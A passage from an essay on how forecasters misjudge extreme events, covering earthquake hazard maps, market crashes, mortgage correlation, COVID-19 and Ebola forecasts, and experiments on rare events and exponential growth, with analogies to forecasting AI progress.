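Japan's hazard map gave some of the places that shook hard in 2011 less than a 0.1% chance of such shaking in 30 years. Stein and colleagues argue that surprises like this are too common to blame on bad luck. The 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, which killed more than 80,000 people, struck a fault that the map there rated as low hazard because it had been quiet recently. In Christchurch, New Zealand, a 2011 earthquake shook the ground harder than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. Robert Geller, one of Stein's co-authors, had already called for Japan to discard its map, because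 since 1979 the country's deadly earthquakes had struck places with relatively low ratings.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied that the critics were confusing where earthquakes happen with how hard the ground shakes. A hazard map gives the chance that shaking at a particular place will exceed a certain level. A list of deadly earthquakes is a poor test of such a map because deaths also depend on buildings, and the tsunami caused most of the deaths in the 2011 earthquake.

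A few surprises also aren't enough to refute a probabilistic map. If 1,000 towns each have a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years, about one of them should get it even if every probability is right. Stein and colleagues accept this in principle, and they admit that judging the maps only by large earthquakes that happened is unfair. They want seismologists to test the maps against simple alternatives, such as a map that assigns every place the same hazard.

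*Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) tested the official maps against 510 years of shaking in Japan. The maps did worse than uniform or randomly shuffled maps at predicting what share of places would exceed the forecast level, but better at predicting how hard each place would shake. So the maps help identify which places are more dangerous, but their overall probabilities are questionable.

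Hanks and colleagues' defense works for a probability of 0.1%, because one unlucky event doesn't refute it. It doesn't work for the assumption that magnitude 9 earthquakes were impossible, which a single one refutes.

Seismologists have also given probabilities that were too high. Part of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, had produced a magnitude 6 earthquake about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next one would come before 1993, but it came in 2004. A short record that looks regular can lead people to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

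### How California changed its model

The *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, from the Southern California Earthquake Center and its partners, has since addressed the segment problem by allowing an earthquake to spread across several nearby faults. Tohoku was one of the events that prompted the change. The model estimates how often each of more than 250,000 possible ruptures should happen, so that the rates together fit the available evidence, including satellite measurements of how fast the ground is moving.

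The estimated chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake in California within 30 years rose from about 4.7% in the previous version of the forecast to about 7%. The expected rate of earthquakes around magnitude 6.7 fell from one every 4.8 years to one every 6.3 years. The speed at which faults move limits total earthquake activity, so predicting more giant earthquakes means predicting fewer moderate ones. The lower rate also corrected an error in earlier models, which had predicted more moderate earthquakes than California actually had.

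UCERF3 made a fairly small correction, raising the probability of a magnitude 8 earthquake in California to about one and a half times the old estimate. California's previous model had already included earthquakes of that size, whereas Japan's had left out magnitude 9. The lesson from Tohoku was to check which events a model leaves out, and UCERF3 included such a check without raising every probability.

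Modelers still have to judge how easily ruptures cross from one fault to another. The 2023 national model, described in *A comprehensive fault system inversion approach*, covers a wide range of assumptions about this instead of a single one.

### What AI forecasting shares with this case

AI forecasters also have short records. Most current measures of AI ability go back only a few years, so the largest jump on record is a poor guide to the largest possible jump. Forecasters can also make the segment mistake by multiplying the probabilities that progress in computing power, algorithms and the automation of research will speed up, as if they were independent. If AI does much of the work on chips and algorithms, that could speed up all three at once, much as one rupture can break several segments.

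AI has no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law, and we can't derive one from AI Impacts' collection of technological jumps. Under such a law, small jumps would far outnumber large ones, but only six of the collection's 20 clear jumps equaled less than a century of progress at the previous rate. The collection favors dramatic examples, and small jumps are hard to distinguish from noise.

AI also has no equivalent of plate movement. Plates keep moving through a quiet century, building up strain that an earthquake may eventually have to release. A quiet year in AI doesn't make a jump more likely in the same way, although the argument that a better algorithm could exploit existing computing power follows some of the same logic.

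A seismologist who stops treating the largest recorded earthquake as the maximum can calculate a probability to replace the zero, such as the 6% in the example above. An AI forecaster can recognize the same mistake but needs another way to replace the zero, such as estimating how likely the model is to be wrong. In this respect, AI is more like financial markets, which also have heavy tails but no physical law that fixes how often extremes occur.

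## Market crashes that risk models ruled out

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical daily move, so he was describing losses about 25 times that size. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that if daily losses follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, a bank should expect to wait about 10^135 years for one such day, compared with the universe's age of roughly 10^10 years.

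Luck that bad is implausible, so the model must have been wrong. *One Question for David Viniar* (Salmon, 2007) pointed out that markets that month were volatile, but not in any obviously unprecedented way.

Goldman's report, quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), blamed deleveraging (selling assets to repay loans) and thin trading rather than news about the companies whose shares it held. A fund that trades with borrowed money may have to sell when it loses money. Its sales push prices down, and other funds with the same shares then lose money and sell too. Data from calm months contain little of this forced selling. Suppose the standard deviation of a fund's daily returns is usually 0.2%, but forced selling raises it to 2%. A 5% loss is then 25 standard deviations by the old measure but only 2.5 by the new one, and it could easily happen again the next day.

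### What a heavy tail changes

The bell curve also has the wrong shape for daily stock returns, which have heavy tails. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) notes that the crashes of October 1929 and October 1987 were about 12 and 20 times the average daily standard deviation.

A common alternative is Student's t-distribution, whose "degrees of freedom" setting controls how heavy the tails are. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as the bell curve, the chance of a daily loss of more than k standard deviations is 1/2 − (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))/π. For large losses this is close to 0.21/k³, so a loss twice as large is only about eight times rarer. The table shows the average wait for a loss of each size, with 252 trading days in a year.

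| Loss in standard deviations | Bell curve | Student's t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 13,800 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 25 | 10^135 years | 290 years |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for a loss of two standard deviations, so a good record on ordinary days would not reveal the mistake, just as a good record on common earthquakes would not. At five standard deviations, the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Under the heavy-tailed curve, a loss of 12 standard deviations happens about once in 33 years and a loss of 20 about once in 150 years, which makes the crashes of 1929 and 1987 believable.

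Dowd and colleagues accept that real losses have heavy tails but call this irrelevant. They argue that the probability is so small that moving its decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference, and they invite anyone who disagrees to do the calculation. With heavy tails, the table shows one such loss every 290 years on average, which matters in practice to a bank that holds hundreds of different positions, any of which could suffer one.

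But heavy tails do not fully explain Viniar's losses. If days were independent, even the heavy-tailed curve would produce two 25-standard-deviation days in a row only about once in 22 million years. Forced selling can last all week, so days are not independent, and the model needed a standard deviation that rises in a crisis as well as a heavier tail.

It is also hard to know how heavy the tail is. With five degrees of freedom instead of three, the average wait for a five-standard-deviation loss rises only from 2.5 years to 6, but the wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss rises from 290 years to about 15,000. Someone who replaces the bell curve with a heavy-tailed distribution can be fairly confident about how often moderately extreme losses occur and still be wrong by a factor of fifty about the largest ones.

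### Mortgages that defaulted together

Mortgage investors also ended up with near-zero probabilities, but mainly because they underestimated how many loans could fail at once. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted.

Angry Bear's *Find the Mistake* gives an example with 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. The tenth tranche from the bottom fails if at least ten borrowers default. If defaults are independent, that tranche has a 2.82% chance of failing, and a tranche that fails only after 20 defaults has about a 1 in 10 million chance of failing.

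Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each mortgage has a 32% chance of default, and otherwise it has a 2% chance. The average chance is still 5%, so a bank that checked each loan separately would find nothing wrong. But the chance of at least 20 defaults is now about 10%, almost a million times higher than before.

Banks then pooled tranches from many such deals and sliced them up again, creating a type of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Pooling protects well against local problems, such as a factory closing in one town, but not against a national fall in house prices, which hits every pool at once. If 100 tranches all fail in the same 10% of cases, slicing them again can't produce anything with less than a 10% chance of failing.

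The rating agencies were badly organized to notice that mortgage defaults could be correlated. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) describes how one group rated the mortgage securities without any explicit idea of correlation between defaults. Another group took those ratings as given and analyzed the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built from the securities much as if they contained ordinary company debt. Losses on these CDOs reached an estimated $290 billion by October 2008, the largest single category of loss in the crisis.

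Investors generally understood the top rating, AAA, to mean practically no risk of default. By March 2009, about $305 billion (68%) of the roughly $450 billion of such CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 were in formal default, according to press figures cited in *Standard & Poors strike back* (Quiggin, 2009). That figure covers whole CDOs, including tranches known to be risky, but the AAA tranches also did badly. In the CDOs that had been liquidated, holders of the most senior AAA tranches recovered an average of 32% of their money.

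The ordinary mortgage securities held up better. Heitfield (2017) reports that Standard & Poor's first gave AAA ratings to $2.5 trillion of tranches from 2005 to 2007 and later downgraded $660 billion of them. A downgrade is only a judgment that default has become more likely, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the tranches defaulted.

Faulty models were part of the problem, and so were upward adjustments to their results. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that one agency's AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than its own model implied. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would on average have received a BBB. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later performed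 worse. Better correlation estimates would not have helped much if people then adjusted the results upward. The agencies' customers wanted large AAA tranches, so they had reason to welcome such adjustments.

### Finance chiefs and economists

People can make the same kind of error without a formal model. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), at American companies. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

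The return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts. It fell below the range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, so the executives were not simply too optimistic. Their average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, only 59% of returns fell inside the range.

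The 13,346 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return. Ben-David and colleagues account for overlapping forecasts and get a standard error of about 8 points, but 36% is still far below 80%.

The survey did not ask about crashes, but such narrow ranges imply very low probabilities for them. A bell curve fitted to the average CFO's answers has a mean of 5.8% and a standard deviation of 5.5%, which puts the chance of losing 20% or more in a year at about 1 in 700,000. With the historical mean of 8.4% and standard deviation of 13.9%, the chance is about 1 in 50. Ben-David and colleagues found that a bell curve fits yearly returns reasonably well, unlike daily ones, so the problem here is the curve's width rather than its shape. A CFO might have given a much higher figure if asked directly about a 20%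 loss.

Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for a fall in only 5 of those 153. The number rose to 14 by that October and to 118 by October of the recession year itself. False alarms were rare, with 8 among the April forecasts for the other 1,153 country-years. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

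But these economists were forecasting growth, not the probability of a recession. An economist might think a rich country will either grow by 3% or shrink by 2%, roughly the usual forecast and the average recession in An and colleagues' data. If the economist puts the chance of recession at 30% and forecasts the weighted average of the two outcomes, the forecast is 1.5% growth, and a recession would count as missed. The forecast only falls below zero when the chance of recession is above 60%. So the 5 out of 153 is evidence that economists seldom thought a recession was the likely outcome a year ahead, but not that they thought it nearly impossible.

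Economists' forecasts for recession years started out almost the same as their forecasts for other years. They then revised them in the right direction, but too slowly. They may have feared for their reputations, since an economist who wrongly predicts a recession stands out more than one who misses one along with everyone else. But economists also missed strong booms, and in December of a boom year their forecasts for that year were still about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues think the cause is more likely a lack of information, or models that rarely produce large swings, than a lack of incentives.

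### Investors who expect too many crashes

When asked directly about a crash, most investors give a probability that is far too high. Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individuals and professional investors how likely a "catastrophic" crash like those of October 1929 or October 1987 is within six months. Goetzmann and colleagues analyzed 16,214 answers and found an average of 19.3%. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim 2016) gives a median of 10% for 1989 to 2015, so a few very high answers do not explain all of the overestimate.

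Two crashes on that scale occurred between October 1929 and the end of 1988, or about 118 half-years, which gives a rate of 1.7% per half-year. Because there were only two events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 6%. The median investor's estimate is above that range.

To test whether the wording of the question had frightened people, Goetzmann and colleagues gave 500 people online different versions of the question, including one without the word "catastrophic" and one that replaced the two dates with "20%". The answers hardly changed. Investors who gave high probabilities were also more inclined to sell their shares, so they seem to have believed their answers.

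Investors also tended to give higher probabilities after a moderate earthquake within 30 miles of their home, though such an earthquake gives no information about the stock market. Kim reports that negative newspaper articles after a market fall were associated with higher crash estimates, while positive articles had no effect. Both results fit the idea that people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind or when they feel afraid. Laboratory experiments have also found that people overweight small probabilities in some settings.

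The price of insurance against crashes seems to point the same way, but it is weaker evidence. A put option on a share index pays out if the index falls below a set level. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes cite an estimate that people who bought puts against very large falls lost an average of 95% of their money every month. Buyers can lose this much by chance even when puts are fairly priced, so the losses don't prove that buyers overrated crashes. For example, a put that costs $1 and pays $100 in a crash is fairly priced if a crash happens in one month out of a hundred on average. There is still a 30% chance of ten years without a crash, during which the buyer loses everything every month.

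For this reason, Broadie and colleagues' *Understanding Index Option Returns* finds that the returns from selling such puts are not statistically inconsistent with standard pricing models. Chambers, Foy and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison in *Index Option Returns* and could generally reject those models, so buyers may have paid a significant premium.

Even a real premium would not show that buyers had the wrong probability, since people knowingly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The dealers who sell options also charge for carrying a concentrated risk. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, find that index options were overpriced in the past but that the premium has shrunk to about zero since around 2010, as dealers' risks and costs fell. They also used ordinary share trading to construct imitation options going back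 to 1926, and found no premium. This suggests that dealers' costs, rather than fear among investors in general, explain most of the old premium. Goetzmann and colleagues estimate from option prices that a 15% fall within six months had a probability of 6.2%, close to the historical frequency. Investors gave a single-day crash, a much rarer event, three times that probability.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

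CFOs and investors were answering different questions. The average CFO in effect gave a 10% chance that shares would lose more than 2.7% in a year, while the median investor gave a 10% chance of a historic one-day crash within six months. The CFOs started from a central guess and estimated how far the market might move from it. People who estimate this way tend to make the range too narrow, and they can do it without ever thinking about a crash. The investors had to think about a crash to answer, and many of them probably had no good idea of how rare such days are.

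The builders of risk models are more like the CFOs. They measure the usual variation and extrapolate from it, so their models assign almost no probability to anything missing from the data, such as forced selling or a national fall in house prices. Banks also had a motive to leave the estimated probability of extreme losses low, because regulators let them hold much less capital against highly rated assets.

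AI forecasts come from both kinds of procedure. The AI Futures Project's probability of less than 4% for a 1.7-fold speedup came from a model, and a range around a predicted benchmark score resembles a CFO's range around a predicted return. For forecasts like these, the record in finance is a good reason to suspect that the probabilities of extreme outcomes are too low. The superforecasters' 8% for a threefold acceleration and their near-zero answers about world energy use came from direct questions about named events, and investors' answers to that kind of question were too high. Superforecasters have much better records than Shiller's investors, though, and may not share their bias.

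## Forecasts of epidemics that grew faster or slower than expected

In April 2020, British experts forecast how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Their median answer was 30,000, but the official count reached 75,346. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports how 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public answered this and three other questions. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess, then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

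| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts' ranges that held | Public's ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |

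The public thought the disease was more than three times as deadly as it was, but underestimated the number of infections by a factor of about 25. The experts came much closer, perhaps because they knew the early estimates of the fatality rate. Their ranges were still far too narrow, so they gave too little probability to outcomes outside them. Starting from a best guess may have narrowed the ranges, as it probably did for the finance chiefs. The experts expected too few deaths in the UK but too high a fatality rate worldwide, so they were not consistently optimistic.

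### Disease modelers in early 2020

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed American disease modelers 13 times between February and May 2020. About 19 of the 41 participants answered each survey, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into one forecast. In the first four surveys, the median of this forecast for confirmed US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, it was on average only 2.5% too high, though overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average.

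In mid-March, 18 of the modelers estimated the smallest, most likely and largest number of cases for March 29. The count that day was 139,061. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was higher than the largest number given by 15 of the 18. Taken literally, those 15 ranges gave zero probability to what happened less than two weeks later.

The same modelers did much better on total deaths in 2020. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The count reached about 337,000. A computational model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The yearly total was probably easier to predict because it depends mostly on how many people eventually catch the disease and how many of them die, while the count on a particular day depends on exactly how fast the disease is spreading.

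By early May, the modelers' median forecast was 256,000 deaths, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 197,000. So the generalists on Metaculus were further below the outcome than the domain experts, as generalists also were on AI benchmarks. But Recchia and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasters seem to have beaten the modelers on several other COVID-19 questions.

### How a small error becomes a large one

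Suppose a city has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every four. After six days, the forecaster expects 283 cases and there are 400, a gap that patchy testing could easily hide. After 40 days, the forecaster expects about 100,000 cases and there are about a million. The ratio of actual to expected cases after t days is 2^(t/3 − t/4), or 2^(t/12), so it doubles every 12 days.

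A forecaster can also start from the wrong number of current infections. In the spring of 2020, the modelers' median estimates of the share of American infections that tests had found ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later estimates for early March are as low as 0.1%. The modelers were partly wrong about the present, like the forecasters who didn't realize how good AI already was at virology questions. If infections double every three days and the true number is a hundred times the estimate, the epidemic is about 20 days ahead of where the forecaster thinks it is.

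The same arithmetic applies to any steady exponential trend, whatever its cause, and to any process that feeds on itself, including AI research if the feedback argument is right. Over two years, METR's time horizon would grow 11-fold at its old rate and 100-fold at its recent one. Many people in experiments misunderstand exponential growth, but even a forecaster who understands it perfectly will be wrong by a factor of nine after choosing the wrong rate.

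Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that uncertain growth can also produce a heavy tail. If an outbreak starts with one case and has an even chance of stopping before each doubling, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 1,024 cases and about a 1 in a million chance of reaching a million. The chance halves with each doubling, so an outbreak ten times as large is only about ten times rarer.

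Epidemics eventually stop doubling because they run out of people to infect or people change their behavior. A forecaster who extends the early growth for too long will overshoot, possibly by as much as others undershoot. Uncertainty about growth is a reason to widen the forecast range in both directions.

### How often severe pandemics happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They had usable death counts for 182, and knew or presumed that most of the others were small. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how epidemics end. For each epidemic, they calculated an intensity, defined as annual deaths as a share of the world's population.

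The intensities closely fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve often used for extremes. In its tail, the chance of exceeding an intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so exceeding ten times that intensity is only about a fifth as likely. Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of new epidemics each year from 2000 to 2019. They estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should happen about once every 59 years, which is a 1.7% chance each year, or 16% over a decade.

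A rough count supports this. A table in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) puts the 1957 flu at 2 million deaths over two calendar years, about the same intensity as COVID-19. Including the much worse flu of 1918, there have been three such pandemics in about a century.

But COVID-19 killed as many people as it did despite lockdowns, while the older epidemics mostly ran their course. Marani and colleagues cite modeling in which some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without such measures. An epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 should happen about every 209 years, which is a 0.5% chance each year. Their widely repeated 38% chance of seeing a COVID-like pandemic in a 100-year lifetime refers to this more intense event. For the intensity that COVID-19 actually had, the same calculation gives 82%. The yearly probability of "another COVID-19"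 is therefore either near zero or merely low, depending on which of the two events the question is about.

The 95% interval around the 59 years is 55 to 64, which is far too narrow to cover everything that could be wrong. It comes from randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%. Random errors largely cancel out across many records, but errors in the same direction do not. Cirillo and Taleb admit that historical death counts are "very often anecdotal", and even for the 1918 flu their range is 17 million to 100 million.

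Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu has varied between 0.27% and 1.9% since 1600, because new epidemics have been much more common in some periods than in others. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the chance would roughly triple from its present level. Better vaccines would lower it, but we can't estimate by how much from an analysis that leaves out modern medicine.

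Cirillo and Taleb went back further, to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They estimate the average death toll rather than a yearly probability. The tail is so heavy that this average looks infinite, meaning that it never settles down as data accumulate, because a single new disaster can dominate the total. The true average can't be infinite, since no disease can kill more people than exist. Correcting for this limit raises the average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths from 13.9 million in the raw data to 20.1 million.

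Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that a log-normal distribution, whose average is finite, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. Under both the power law and the log-normal that Corral fitted, about a third of epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people would kill a million. But 2.9% of them would kill a billion under the power law, and only 0.4% under the log-normal. No recorded epidemic has come close to killing a billion people, so the data can't show which distribution is right.

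### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a new flu virus infected up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that many experts already expected a pandemic within a few years. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent specialist, wrote that pandemics came every eleven years. He based this on the pandemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968, which gave him only two intervals, fewer than seismologists had at Parkfield.

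In 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate everyone in the country against swine flu. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. In December officials halted the program because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, seemed to be more common among vaccinated people. Early surveillance suggested that it was about seven times as common, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*.

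Most of the experts' probabilities for a swine flu pandemic in 1976 were reasonable, though the episode is often remembered as a wildly wrong forecast. In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that most of the government's vaccine advisers privately thought a pandemic had a 2% to 20% chance. The advisers gave these numbers only in later interviews, so hindsight may have lowered them. At the time nobody argued over numbers, and the memo that went to the White House called a pandemic a "strong possibility". Officials were proud of refusing to be more precise. Nobody can check the calibration of that phrase, and readers could take it to mean far more than 20%.

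A low probability can still justify action. The program cost $137 million, so if the chance of a pandemic was 2%, it was worth the money, ignoring side effects, if it would have prevented about $7 billion of harm in a pandemic. An official quoted in the chapter *Cooper Endorses* thought no government could tell voters afterwards that it had done nothing because the chance was "just two or five percent".

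The harder question was whether to inject people before a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, an adviser, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead, but never got an answer. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, and his staff thought waiting was too dangerous because the vaccine took two weeks to work and flu could spread across a city in that time. In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue for making the vaccine at once but vaccinating only after an agreed trigger, such as another outbreak of a given size. Sencer lost his job over the program, but thirty years later he and Millar still maintained that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

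### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014, the same agency, by then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January 2015. *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) puts the reported total on January 25 at 22,092 cases and 8,810 deaths, including those in Guinea. The projection allowed for unreported cases, so the figures are not directly comparable, but underreporting explains only a small part of the gap.

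The 1.4 million figure is usually defended as a description of what would happen without further intervention or changes in behavior, not a prediction, and both followed. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* describes how the CDC later used its model to estimate the effect of these units and centers in Liberia. In the version fitted to actual cases, 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% were in community care or similar settings with a lower risk of spreading the disease. To estimate what would have happened without these measures, the CDC moved those patients into the group at home without effective isolation.

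This defense is partly right. But the estimate of how many cases the response prevented comes from the model whose forecast is in question, so it isn't independent evidence that the forecast was sound. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) also reports that cases were already falling by October in the county around Monrovia, which had about half of Liberia's cases. Treatment centers take time to build, so the ones the projection prompted probably don't explain all of such an early decline.

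Other Ebola forecasts were also too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts which found that only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios still predicted more deaths than occurred, which can't be explained by an assumption of no intervention.

### Scoring a warning that people act on

Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and that a warning has an 80% chance of making them act. The overall chance after a warning is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. If these estimates are right and the forecaster publishes only the 40%, about one in eight such warnings will come true. Readers who take the 40% as the overall chance will conclude that the forecaster exaggerates about threefold.

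One solution is to publish a forecast for each scenario and score only the one for the scenario that occurs. McAndrew and Reich asked their modelers to do this for three states that were considering whether to reopen. For Texas, the pooled forecast for mid-June 2020 was 1,358 cases a day if the state kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas loosened them, so only the first forecast could be checked, and it was off by 23%.

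It can also be hard to tell which of two conditional forecasts to score. Washington State reopened 25 of its 39 counties, and McAndrew and Reich scored the forecast that assumed no accelerated reopening. That forecast was 5% off, while the other was 76% off. Their choice is defensible, but judges should ideally decide which forecast to score before they know the number of cases.

Warnings about AI have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 assume that developers don't deliberately slow down. If they do slow down and the predicted events don't happen that year, the outcome won't show whether the forecasts were right. A warning could also speed up development if companies or governments took it as a reason to hurry.

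Forecasters shouldn't be able to excuse every miss by saying that their warning worked. To prevent this, they can state in advance what would count as a slowdown and add forecasts for the next few months, before anyone has had time to respond. The CDC's Ebola projection would have been easier to judge by the number of cases in the following three weeks than by the total four months later. Similarly, AI forecasters could publish predictions of the next few models' scores alongside their warning about takeoff.

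## Experiments on how people judge small probabilities and fast growth

It is hard to tell why a forecast of a crash or an epidemic failed, because bad data, bad models, incentives and bad luck can all cause the same error. Psychologists can separate some of these causes in the laboratory, where they often set the true probabilities themselves. They have found several habits that lower people's estimates of rare events and several that raise them.

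### Experience and description

People tend to neglect rare outcomes they know only from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each click showed one random payoff from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

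One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had only clicked.

Small samples explain much of this underweighting of rare events. The typical student clicked about 15 times in total, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven clicks. Some researchers think small samples account for the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain. Small samples alone are a problem for forecasting AI, because someone can easily follow the field for decades without seeing a rare jump or acceleration.

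The effect reverses when people read about a rare outcome. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 72% of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to getting 5 pounds for certain. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The gamble and the certain amount are worth the same on average, so most people acted as if 1 in 1,000 were a bigger chance than it is.

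But these experiments measure people's choices rather than their forecasts, and someone who pays too much for a lottery ticket may know the odds exactly. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of such choices, only requires people to act "as if" they overweighted small probabilities, as *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes. So the experiments give only indirect support to the idea that a vivid scenario raises the probability people state.

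Experience can also quickly override a description of the odds. In a later experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to take the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people neglect a rare outcome less when it is also extreme. This might reduce neglect of an AI takeoff, but nobody has experienced one.

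In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) describes the same reversal in forecasting, where people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then overweight them. That would fit both the finance chiefs, whose ranges left too little room for a crash, and the investors, who overestimated the chance of one when asked.

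### Growth that people continue too slowly

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. One series was a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. It grew about 2.7-fold a year, so five more years at that rate would bring it to about 22,000.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* gives a simple model that describes the answers well. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extrapolate it as if it grew by a factor of αe^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the imagined pollution index grows by only 22% a year and reaches about 400. Tenfold growth a year becomes 58%. The paper also found that a longer series doesn't help, so a lack of information doesn't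 seem to be the problem.

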